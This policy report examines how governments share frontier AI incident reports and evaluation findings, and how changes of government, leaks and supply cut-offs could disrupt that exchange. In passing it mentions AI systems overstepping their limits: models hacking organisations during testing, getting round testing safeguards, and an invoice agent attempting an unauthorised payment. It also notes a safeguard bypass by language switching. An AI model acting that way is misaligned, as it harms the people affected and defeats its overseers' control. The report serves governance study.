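# Designing the international sharing of AI incidents and evaluation findings to survive changes of government

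## What governments exchange about frontier AI, and through which arrangements

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, while people and firms in nearly every country use them. When a frontier model causes serious harm, or a test shows that it could, the developer's own staff usually learn of it first. The government under whose law the developer operates (the host government) may hear next, and other governments depend on someone telling them.

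Governments have begun to build ways to share information about frontier AI. Since November 2024 they have set up a network of official testing institutes, signed two declarations, discussed a pilot scheme for incident reports and agreed on an alert line between Washington and Beijing. Each arrangement works only while its partner governments, meaning those that send or receive information through it, want it to. Political turnover can end that support. In this report, the term means a change of government, or of a sitting government's priorities, that alters how the government treats its commitments to partners.

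### Four kinds of information, three things to do with it

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or escaped its developer's or user's control. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) refers to an example from July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did little or no harm. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to handle its invoices. The agent tries to send a large unauthorised payment, but the bank's transfer limit stops it.

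Evaluation findings are the results of testing a model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards. Testers might find, for example, that a model refuses to write malicious code when asked in English but complies when asked in another language. Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking or misusing AI systems and how they do it. It might include the accounts a criminal gang opened with a chatbot provider and the wording it used to get help with ransomware.

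Officials can use the information they receive in quite different ways, and discussions of AI policy often fail to distinguish them. The clearest attempt to do so is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

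Information sharing, as the Forum uses the term, is continuous and runs in several directions. Developers, researchers and governments tell one another what they have found before anything has gone wrong. They usually have no duty to do so, so sharing depends on trust and quickly stops once participants fear that candour will lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. Incident reporting runs one way and starts when an event crosses a written threshold. The company then notifies a designated authority, normally because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, in real time and under uncertainty. The developer's technical, legal and security staff usually lead it, and government agencies join in serious cases.

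The Forum warns that a designer who confuses these activities can undermine all of them. If joining a sharing group exposes a company to new reporting duties, the company will share less. If the definition of a reportable incident is too broad, serious cases become hard to find among trivial ones, so the Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. A deadline set on the assumption that the company has already found the root cause leads to premature, unreliable reports. And an office that can receive reports may have nobody who can act on them. Companies that would have to file the reports have an interest in narrow definitions, so the Forum's advice on thresholds deserves some discount, but the case for distinguishing these activities does not depend on that interest.

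The brief does not cover how reports pass from one government to another. A developer may report promptly and fully to its host government, as some company reporting laws now require, but the report may go no further. Officials decide separately whether to share it with another country, and that decision needs its own rule.

### A network that exchanges methods

The oldest arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it and gave it a new mandate, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses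 on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

The network's members now concentrate on the science of measuring what AI systems can do, and this is what they exchange. CADE presents the old mandate, with its attention to institutional safety frameworks, as narrower than the new one. But for anyone who hoped governments would use the network to warn each other, the new mandate is the narrower one.

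Their meeting in Seoul in July 2026 illustrates what they exchange. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the members had just completed their first joint guidance document, written mainly for outside organisations that test models. It covers how to define what a test is for and choose a benchmark to match, how to keep results comparable, how to draw out the most a model can do, and what logs to keep. Comparability determines whether one government can use another's work, because two institutes that run the same model with different settings, or mark its answers by different criteria, can reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous.

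Members also publish essays on questions they have not settled. In one, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but practise "selective disclosure", holding back datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Its reasons are that such material could be misused and that a published test can leak into the next model's training data and spoil the result. The essay covers what evaluators should publish, and not the harder question of what they should send privately to a partner government.

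None of this is binding. AISI describes guidance, tools and discussion, but mentions no duty on members to report incidents or hand over evaluation findings, and no procedure for a member that stops contributing. A government that loses interest can send fewer people to the meetings without breaking a promise. The network has at least outlasted a change of administration in Washington two months after its founding, though with a different name and mandate.

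### Declarations, and a proposal to try something

Incident reports reached the multilateral agenda in September 2026. On the 21st, leaders from 20 countries, including Norway, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the President of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page statement timed for the United Nations General Assembly. They noted that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also called on United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

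The signatories mention sharing incidents only once, when they call on governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They did not specify who would report, to whom or about what. Their statement is an appeal to governments, including their own, and other leaders can still endorse it. The signatories did not commit to sharing anything, so they did not need a clause on partners that stop sharing. The leaders of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea are not among the signatories.

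Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered a more practical idea five weeks later, on 28 October, at a virtual meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for the European Commission and 22 countries. Aviation authorities study accidents and near misses so that other airlines can avoid them, and Wong wanted interested countries to try the same with AI. According to AsiaOne, participants would first agree on common incident categories and what information to include. They would then explore how to collect and exchange it securely, see what works, and only then consider a wider framework. Small groups of countries from different regions would lead particular pieces of work.

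Wong observed that what is known about the safety of frontier models currently comes from the companies that make them, although the businesses and governments that use the models also experience serious failures and near misses. Many of those cases fall below the thresholds of existing reporting requirements. A scheme that collected them would let a country with no frontier developer contribute information of its own, and would give it a source that another country's government could not cut off. The scheme would not cover what happens inside a developer's laboratory before a model is released. When Wong described the pilot, it was still a proposal with no list of participants, so it placed no obligations on anyone.

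The fullest text so far came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it under the more often used title, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

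The signatories state that they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alert systems essential. Their wording is weaker on specific measures. They "recognize the value of" strengthening existing reporting arrangements between companies, between governments, and from companies to governments. The aim is to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information on serious cyber incidents, incidents of lost control over AI, and other early signs of serious harm. On new arrangements, they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could recognise the value of these measures without sending its partners any information.

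The declaration's other promises are firmer. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training. Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. These are still political commitments rather than treaty obligations, a difference that matters when designing notification duties. The signatories set no deadlines, name no secretariat and do not address withdrawal or non-compliance. They do see a role for NAAIMES in making evaluation methods and results more comparable.

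The United States, China, the European Union, Germany and South Korea did not sign. Nor did Australia, Kenya, Singapore or Spain, which had taken a visible part in earlier efforts or would be natural partners in an exchange. Among companies, Google and Meta did not sign, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did. Those three operate under US law, so if the US government later restricts what they may tell foreigners, their signatures will not help the other signatories much.

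### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which host most of the leading AI developers, have held separate bilateral talks. Their presidents agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva the following May, according to researchers at Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes that meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The US administration then changed, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in advance that the first AI dialogue under President Trump would take place in September 2026, some twenty months into his term.

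China and the US held their first dialogue on AI during their regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents at the dialogue and kept the dispute over chip exports out of the talks. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the alert system at their Washington summit a few days later.

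China and the United States agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The published agreement on the channel is one sentence long. The White House version, which ChinaTechNews reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differs only in using "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". SI is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

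In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

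Most of the design remains unpublished. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident or a deadline for the recipient's response. It is also unknown whether the recipient may warn other countries, which may matter most to those countries.

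Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main AI news Bessent reported afterwards was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains nothing about the incident channel. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

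Neither published sentence sets a penalty for silence or a procedure for suspending the channel, and neither specifies what happens to it under a new president. Trump tied the stability of the relationship to himself and Xi, telling Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

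In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms looked like an attempt to make the stability more durable. He may be right about the intention, but durable working-level contact needs named offices with written procedures, and the two governments have not shown that they have any for AI incidents. The AI dialogue is also linked to the trade talks and could end if they collapse. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

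### Who hears first

The membership lists overlap less than the declarations' shared language suggests. The Singapore pilot is not in the table because it has no members yet.

| Government | NAAIMES | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| France, Japan, United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | No |
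| Australia, European Union, Kenya, Singapore | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany and 11 others | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | Yes | No |

Canada is the only country in all three multilateral columns. The United States, which hosts more of the leading developers than any other country, belongs to a network that exchanges test methods and has agreed to a channel for alerting China, its main rival. But none of these public arrangements commits it to passing incident reports to its allies. China has made such a commitment only to the United States.

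All six members of the Frontier Model Forum belong to American corporate groups, and the Forum's exchange of safety information began as a pilot among them. The Norwegian or Kenyan government therefore has few sources of information about a dangerous model: what the developer chooses to publish, what the American or Chinese government chooses to share, and what its own citizens and companies encounter. Governments with capable testing institutes can add their own findings if developers give them access to the models.

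The effect of a change of government therefore depends on which country it happens in. If an American administration lost interest in the exchange, the other partners would lose most of what they now learn through official channels about the models their citizens use every day. They would lose less if a new Norwegian government did so, because Norway sponsored the recent declarations but contributes only modestly to the exchange.

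## How a change of government can disrupt the exchange

A new government that dislikes an information exchange can remain a member, keep reading what others send and contribute less, so it has little reason to announce that it is leaving. Designers therefore have to plan for other failures as well as departure, which is the easiest to see.

### Seven ways a partner can fail

| What the partner does | Who loses | How soon it shows |
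|---|---|---|
| Stops sending | Every receiver, most of all those with no developer or testing institute of their own | Within days if reports are due on fixed dates; perhaps months if they are due only after an incident |
| Sends less accurate information | Receivers who act on it, and the people they advise | Often years, and only if someone has an independent figure to compare |
| Leaks | The sender, the developer whose weakness is now public, and anyone attackers can reach through it | Within hours if a newspaper publishes it; perhaps never if a hostile service obtains it |
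| Uses information for a purpose the sender rejects | The sender, which may share the legal or political blame, and whoever the use harms | When the use becomes public, usually weeks or months later |
| Uses access as leverage | The receiver that depends most on the supply, and later the supplier, as others send it less | At once to the target, who has to hear the threat; later to everyone else |
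| Withdraws money, or the legal cover that lets agencies and companies share without fear of prosecution or lawsuits | The shared body, its poorest members, and companies that had relied on the protection | On a date in a budget or statute, often with months of warning |
| Leaves | Both sides | On announcement, usually before the exit takes effect |

Silence is hard to interpret in an exchange of incident reports. A partner that owes a report only when something serious happens can send nothing for six months, and the others cannot tell whether it had no serious incidents or changed its policy on sharing them. If it owed a weekly bulletin and missed two, everyone could see that something had changed.

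Leaks and misuse can start at the top of a government, where staff vetting offers no protection. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* describes how President Trump disclosed sensitive counterterrorism intelligence to Russian officials in the Oval Office in 2017, alarming the Middle Eastern partner that had supplied it. An AI exchange would carry similar risks. A description of how testers defeated a model's safeguards can help a partner government protect its hospitals, but that government's hackers could also use it for attacks. Fear of misuse also makes senders share less, as when Britain reportedly narrowed what it tells Washington about suspected drug boats that American forces might strike. The last two rows of the table also have recent precedents. The United States has left the World Health Organization and cut funding for cyber information-sharing organisations.

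### What populist governments do to the data they send

The best statistical evidence on political turnover and information concerns populist leaders, who divide society into the true people and a corrupt elite and claim that they alone represent the people. In *Global Governance under Populism*, a working paper later published in the journal *World Politics*, Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) argue that such leaders deprive international organisations of scientific data in two ways. They cut budgets and replace experts at home, which leaves less data to send. They also deliberately withhold data, because they see the organisations as foreign elites who constrain their country. An official at an energy and environment organisation told the researchers that getting data from such governments was like "pulling teeth".

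To test the argument, they took 252 health, energy and environment indicators from the World Bank's main development database for 1990 to 2018. For each country and year, they calculated the share of indicators with no figure. They matched these shares to an existing dataset that classifies 1,482 leaders, 51 of them as populists, based on the academic literature. Their regressions compare a country under a populist with the same country under other leaders, adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year. They also control for democracy, right-wing ideology, income and participation in International Monetary Fund (IMF) programmes.

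Comparing each country with itself is essential because the raw averages show the opposite pattern. About 54% of the figures are missing under populists and 59% under other governments, since many populists govern richer countries with better statistics.

When a populist takes office, the share of missing indicators rises by about 7% of a standard deviation, or three to four more missing indicators out of the 252. Carnegie and colleagues consider this comparable to a seven-point fall on a standard 21-point scale of democracy. The effect is clearest for the indicators that governments supply directly, which are roughly half of the total, where it is 5% to 8% of a standard deviation. They found no significant effect for non-scientific indicators, which are mostly economic, or for figures that outside bodies estimate, although some supplementary tests did show one for the outside estimates.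 The main result holds when the United States is excluded.

These effects are small. The average populist government in the data still reports nearly everything it reported before, so a designer who prepares only for a sudden break would miss the more usual small decline in reporting.

To assess accuracy, the same researchers compared the greenhouse gas emissions that developed countries must report to the United Nations every year with independent estimates by European researchers. The gap between the two was about 25% wider under populist governments. The errors ran in both directions, which suggests weakened agencies more than a plan to understate emissions. Deliberate falsification would also be difficult because United Nations reviewers check the submissions. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a testing institute that has lost its experienced staff and, in good faith, reports that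 a dangerous model is safe.

A government that deliberately withheld its figures would look like any other for at least a year, because most figures arrive late anyway. In the edition of the World Bank database that follows a given year, 97% of that year's figures are still missing. The share falls to 47% after two years and levels off at about 30% after four. Reporting tends to recover within three years of a populist's departure, but the direct comparison of the two years before and after covers only 33 observations and is not statistically significant. Some of the apparent recovery may also come from the World Bank filling gaps from other sources.

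The study is observational, so some unmeasured change could both bring populists to power and reduce reporting. Carnegie and colleagues tested several candidates, including economic crises and nationalism, and the result held. Applying the result to AI is harder. The study looked at populist governments and was not designed to detect the effects of a conventional government that classifies more information or moves its testers to military work. Health and environment statistics are also routine and mostly public, whereas AI incident reports are irregular and sensitive and usually begin inside a company. The result applies best to AI evaluation findings, because they too depend on funded government scientists and on ministers who let them report.

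Leaders who attack an international body in public can still cooperate with it in private. Using IMF archives, Carnegie, Clark and Kaya (2024) found in *Private Participation* that populists prefer to engage with the Fund in concealed ways, which bring the benefits of membership without the political damage at home of a visible association. According to Louis's (2026) review, *Le populisme à l’assaut de la gouvernance mondiale*, Carnegie and Clark's 2026 book, *Global Governance Under Fire*, shows that the leaders who attack the IMF most fiercely in public are also the keenest to remain members.

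A president's speech against global AI governance is therefore a poor predictor of whether his technical staff will keep answering messages. A low-profile working channel might survive when a summit declaration would not. The comparison with the IMF is imperfect, because the IMF lends money and an AI exchange offers only information, so a sceptical government would have less reason to stay. Quiet participation also has the drawback that if the public does not know its government takes part, nobody at home will object when it stops.

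Carnegie and Clark's book also describes how international organisations respond to hostile leaders. They can appease or work around either the leader or the voters who support him. Clark explains in the Kellogg Institute's *Ricky Clark Book launch* that an organisation can work around a leader by getting the money or information he used to provide from other states or organisations, which freezes out the hostile member. He adds that this makes the organisation less democratic, because its purpose is to bring together governments that disagree. Louis doubts that a single label suits bodies as different as those in the book, and suspects that some are more exposed than others.

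An AI exchange would be among the exchanges more exposed to a change of government. If a new Canadian government stopped sending evaluation findings, British or Japanese testers could examine many of the same models. But no other government can replace the United States as a source of information on incidents inside American developers. If it stopped sharing, other countries would have to rely on the developers themselves or on their own tests of models already on the market.

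### When the main supplier cuts its partners off

The United States has several times restricted intelligence to close partners, and in the best-known case it did so after the partner changed its foreign policy. Britain joined the European Economic Community in January 1973. That summer Edward Heath's government briefed its new European partners on its private talks with the Nixon administration about a transatlantic declaration of principles. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, concluded that anything he told the British might reach the rest of Europe. In the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President’s Assistant*, he said he was "cutting them off from intelligence special information they are getting here". He planned to describe the step as a reassessment of all liaison relationships and to have the agency heads carry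 it out so that it did not come from the White House.

Bill Bonsall, the new director of GCHQ, Britain's agency for intercepting communications, flew to Washington amid panic in London, according to Air Mail's book review *The Real Special Relationship*. Within weeks British officials were again briefing the Americans on their European talks. When war broke out in the Middle East that October, Heath also retaliated by restricting American spy flights from British bases, and the quarrel lasted until the summer of 1974, according to the University of Warwick's *Transcript of Nixon phone call reveals depth of collapse* (2011).

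Accounts differ on how much intelligence stopped. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, in effect told Kissinger to "drop dead", according to The Cipher Brief's *Trump and Europe’s Intelligence-Sharing Problem*. Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* reports that the CIA and NSA largely ignored the order. E-International Relations' *The Redemption of British-American Special Intelligence Relationship* reports that both agencies temporarily slowed their sharing. Kissinger ordered more than one suspension that year, so the agencies may have obeyed one order and ignored another. The E-International Relations account also relays a BBC journalist's claim that Washington briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Britain again in late 1994, during a disagreement over Bosnia.

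The suspension of intelligence for Ukraine in 2025 was much more public. Trump returned to office in January, and on 28 February he and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled on television in the Oval Office. The United States then halted military aid, and on 5 March the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that it had also paused intelligence sharing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US pauses intelligence sharing with Ukraine, adding pressure for Russia peace deal*. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, and the two governments announced that aid and intelligence would resume (Michigan Public, 2025). The next day the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, confirmed that sharing had restarted, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*.

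The pause in American intelligence sharing lasted about a week, but Ukraine had been using American warnings to activate air defences, move equipment and sound sirens before Russian strikes. Just Security's *What Just Happened* ranks the loss of these warnings as the most serious consequence. It says the pause could also harm the United States. Ukraine might share less of its own intelligence on Russia as a result, and other allies might start to treat the United States as unreliable. Governments usually suspend sharing because they doubt that a partner can keep secrets or will use the information lawfully. Earlier US administrations of both parties had been careful not to use intelligence sharing as a bargaining chip.

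Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence, says in the Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing* that the aim of withholding intelligence was to force Ukraine to negotiate and that "in that respect it has been successful". Ukraine was vulnerable because it had no substitute. Walton explains that some American missile systems need American intelligence to function, and that other countries' data cannot simply take its place. A foreign institute that tests an American developer's unreleased model is similarly vulnerable. However skilled its testers are, they would lose access to the model if Washington told the company to close the institute's account.

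Four months later, in a directive dated 20 July 2025, Gabbard classified all information about the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations that was not already public as NOFORN, a marking that forbids release to any foreign government, according to Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025), which relays a CBS News report. The ban included the other Five Eyes members, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have exchanged intelligence with the United States since the 1940s. It did not cover operational military intelligence, including what the United States gives Ukraine's armed forces. The directive also limited sharing between American agencies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US reportedly halts intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025). All of these details come from unnamed American officials.

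CBS broke the story on 21 August, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks*, so the public learned of the restriction a month late and only because someone told the press. Allied analysts may have noticed sooner that reports on the talks had stopped arriving, but they might have missed the change if they were tracking only the total volume of American reports. An administration could restrict frontier AI findings in the same way, for example by reclassifying everything about models' ability to write malicious code, while still attending every meeting and sending all its other findings.

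### Whether working relationships outlast politicians

Some writers on intelligence think that the system can absorb episodes like these. The Just Security essay on transatlantic intelligence compares it to a network of pipes and valves. Officers limit what particular partners see every day, and they can restrict one subject while still sharing information on others. Analysts and liaison officers who have worked together for years continue to do so after an election, while the strain appears among lawyers, political appointees and the officials who set disclosure policy. The essay cites Germany, which halted part of its internet surveillance for the NSA after the Snowden disclosures, then resumed it under tighter rules. The Cipher Brief points to French and American services that stayed close while their governments fell out over Iraq in 2003.

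The argument is persuasive over years, and British-American cooperation after 1973 fits it well, but working relationships offer little protection over days. According to Walton, the CIA had been operating in Kyiv since at least 2014, and he assumes that its officers worked closely with their Ukrainian counterparts, yet the pause still went ahead. A relationship that recovers within a year does not help a government that needs to know immediately whether a model has escaped its developer's control.

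Exchanges between AI officials also have less to sustain them than the old intelligence alliances do. The Cipher Brief attributes the strength of those alliances to shared circumstances, similar professional cultures and personal ties, and says the partners' interception systems now run on shared infrastructure that would be very hard to separate. By contrast, NAAIMES is two years old, and its members exchange methods. If a new minister replaced the four or five people in an institute who knew their foreign counterparts, the institute would lose most of the relationship. The Cipher Brief raises a similar concern even about the old alliances, because the Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of intelligence staff and put loyalists in senior posts.

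A sharing relationship can also weaken without ending. The Just Security essay describes how officials might move from sharing information unless there is a reason not to, to withholding it unless sharing is clearly safe. They would require legal sign-off in some cases and mark some information for narrower distribution. Each step would be defensible, but partners would receive less information, and receive it later, without any announced change in policy.

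### The odds for a group of ten

As an illustration, we can assume that each partner in a ten-member exchange, the size of NAAIMES, has a 4% chance of turning unreliable in any year, independently of the others. That amounts to a 15% chance for each partner over a four-year term. The 4% is also close to a very crude historical rate. The United States reportedly cut off Five Eyes allies three times in about eighty years (in 1973, 1994 and July 2025), or just under 4% a year, though the public record of secret services surely misses some cut-offs.

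If each of ten partners independently has a 96% chance of staying reliable for a year, the chance that all ten do is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so the chance that at least one fails is 34%. Over five years, the chance of at least one failure rises to 87% (1 − 0.96⁵⁰), and the chance that two or more partners fail is 58%. An exchange that needs all ten to stay reliable is more likely than not to break within two years.

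Partners do not fail independently, because the same inflation, war or migration can turn voters against incumbents in many countries at once, and politicians copy campaigns that succeed abroad. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each partner has a 2% chance of failing, while in the tenth a shared political shock raises it to 22%. Each partner's average risk is still 4% a year, but any two partners are more likely to fail in the same year than if their risks were independent.

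| Outcome for ten partners | Independent | With shared shocks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails within a year | 34% | 26% |
| At least one fails within five years | 87% | 77% |
| Three or more fail in the same year | 0.6% | 3.9% |

When shared shocks cause partners to fail together, the exchange has more years without any trouble, but it is about six times as likely to lose three or more partners in a year as it would be if they failed independently. Even if it keeps two backup partners for each important task, it could lose the main partner and both backups in a single season of elections, which would almost never happen if failures were independent.

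Intelligence services tend to send more to partners who send them more, so when one government holds back, others have a reason to do the same. This further raises the risk that several will hold back at once, even if no other country has an election.

The calculation also counts every partner equally. Any one partner has an 18% chance of failing at some point in five years. If Norway failed, the others would lose a modest contributor. But the United States reportedly supplies 75% to 80% of what the Five Eyes produce, according to Walton. In an AI exchange with a similar imbalance, the 18% chance that the largest contributor fails is a bigger worry than the 87% chance that at least one partner does. Recruiting more small partners would not reduce that 18%.

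## Deciding what each partner receives and may pass on

A government can stop sending information at any time, but it cannot recall what it has already sent. If a partner's government changes, the new ministers inherit every copy on file and may not feel bound by their predecessors' promises about those copies. The sender therefore has to allow for the partner's future governments when deciding what to share.

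Partners can also change their position without an election. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 11 October the administration had dropped its request that the companies withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Washington could block and then restore access to the models, but it could not have done the same with test reports already held in a British archive.

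### A rule for copies that cannot come back

A sender can compare what an item is worth to the recipient with the damage it might do over its whole sensitive life. The rule is to share if

B > H × [1 − (1 − r)ᵀ]

Here B is the expected benefit, H is the harm if the recipient leaks or misuses the item, r is the chance of a leak or misuse in any one year, and T is the number of years the item stays sensitive. The expression in square brackets is the chance of at least one leak or misuse in those T years, if the risk is the same every year.

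If r is 4%, the rate assumed earlier for a partner turning unreliable, the risk is 4% over one year and 18.5% over five (1 − 0.96⁵). The benefits and harms below are invented and have no unit.

| Item | Benefit | Harm | Expected harm over one year | Expected harm over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of an attack on a model's safeguards | 10 | 100 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Alert saying what happened and what to do | 8 | 20 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

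The attack description passes the test over one year but fails it over five. It is not worth sharing if it will stay sensitive for more than about two and a half years. The alert passes over both periods, and would still pass over five years if the recipient's annual risk, r, were 9% instead of 4%, so a sender can be right to share it even if the estimate of r is badly wrong. This matters because nobody knows the true rate. Counting every unreliable partner as one that leaks overstates the danger, since many would only stop communicating. The danger is also understated if the estimate ignores spies who steal from reliable partners.

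Officials can often estimate how long an item will stay sensitive more easily than they can predict how a partner's politics will change. A list of stolen passwords loses its value when the users change them. An attack on a model's safeguards remains useful until developers have fixed every model it works on, and they cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A set of questions and answers about making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. If officials cannot say when an item will become harmless, they should assume it will stay sensitive for a long time.

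Senders can also make sharing safer by waiting. If a developer expects to fix a flaw in two months, a partner that needs the technical details only for research can receive them in the third month, when they would be less useful to an attacker. A partner whose hospitals are under attack cannot wait, but it mostly needs the alert rather than the technical details.

A second leak of the same item usually adds little harm, so each extra recipient adds less expected harm than the one before. Giving the attack description to the first partner adds 18.5 to the expected harm over five years, while giving it to a ninth adds only 3.6. An official who considers each request separately may therefore refuse the first partner but approve the ninth if someone else has already sent out eight copies. Officials should instead choose all the recipients at the start, comparing the total benefit to them with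 the harm from a leak multiplied by the chance that at least one of them leaks it. A partner that has no testers and runs none of the affected systems adds risk and almost no benefit.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

The benefit and harm of sharing an item depend on what kind of information it is. Lara Thurnherr of King's College London has made the most detailed attempt to classify the information that AI safety institutes hold. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should send to the network now called NAAIMES.

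She sees several reasons for them to share. If institutes agree on how to test models, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Sharing also builds trust in the two countries that know most, and it lets other institutes contribute to research without repeating work. But she also worries about leaks and about offending the companies that supply the information.

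Her framework turns those worries into two questions about any item that seems useful to share. Does it include sensitive or proprietary information? And if it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or threaten national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network, though they might still give it to particular allies. They should decide anything else case by case.

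| Thurnherr's tier | What she places there | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Definitions of an AI incident; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; lessons on running an institute | A rival or criminal could do little with it |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods; test results sent after a model's release; early research; risk estimates and forecasts | Methods that draw out dangerous capabilities could help people misuse them, and detailed results may anger the developer |
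| "High Trust": keep from the network for now | Test results sent before release; access to unreleased models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; model weights and other trade secrets | A leak could help thieves, commercial rivals or hostile states |

The tier for a test result can change when the model is released. Before release, a competitor could learn from the result what is coming. After release, anyone can try the model, so keeping the result secret matters less. The tier can also depend on the level of detail. Thurnherr would withhold full reports of cyber incidents from the network but thinks institutes might share less detailed versions.

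Her concern about companies has a practical basis in Britain. AISI has no legal power to make developers hand over models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). If a developer's trade secrets turned up in a third country, the developer could stop cooperating, and the institute would lose future findings as well as that company's trust. A sender should count that loss as part of H.

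Thurnherr scores the danger of a leak by type of information but treats all partners in the network as a single recipient. She notes that members may leave or join and that her proposal will need frequent revision, but she does not consider that a member might stay and become less trustworthy, or what would then happen to the copies it already holds. She also does not estimate how likely a leak is or how long an item will remain sensitive.

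This gap matters most in her top tier, where the fallback is to share with "specific trusted allies". Almost anyone would count Britain and the United States as such allies, yet in 2026 the White House still tried to put itself between American developers and British testers. Her categories also omit reports of a model causing harm, which an incident exchange would mostly deal with, though they cover definitions of AI incidents and cyber incidents at AI companies.

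The Canadian institute's essay on selective disclosure, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also gives no test for deciding when a trusted body no longer deserves trust. It proposes different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. It mentions NAAIMES members among those who could receive, over secure channels, results that document ways round a model's safeguards. Thurnherr is more cautious about such methods.

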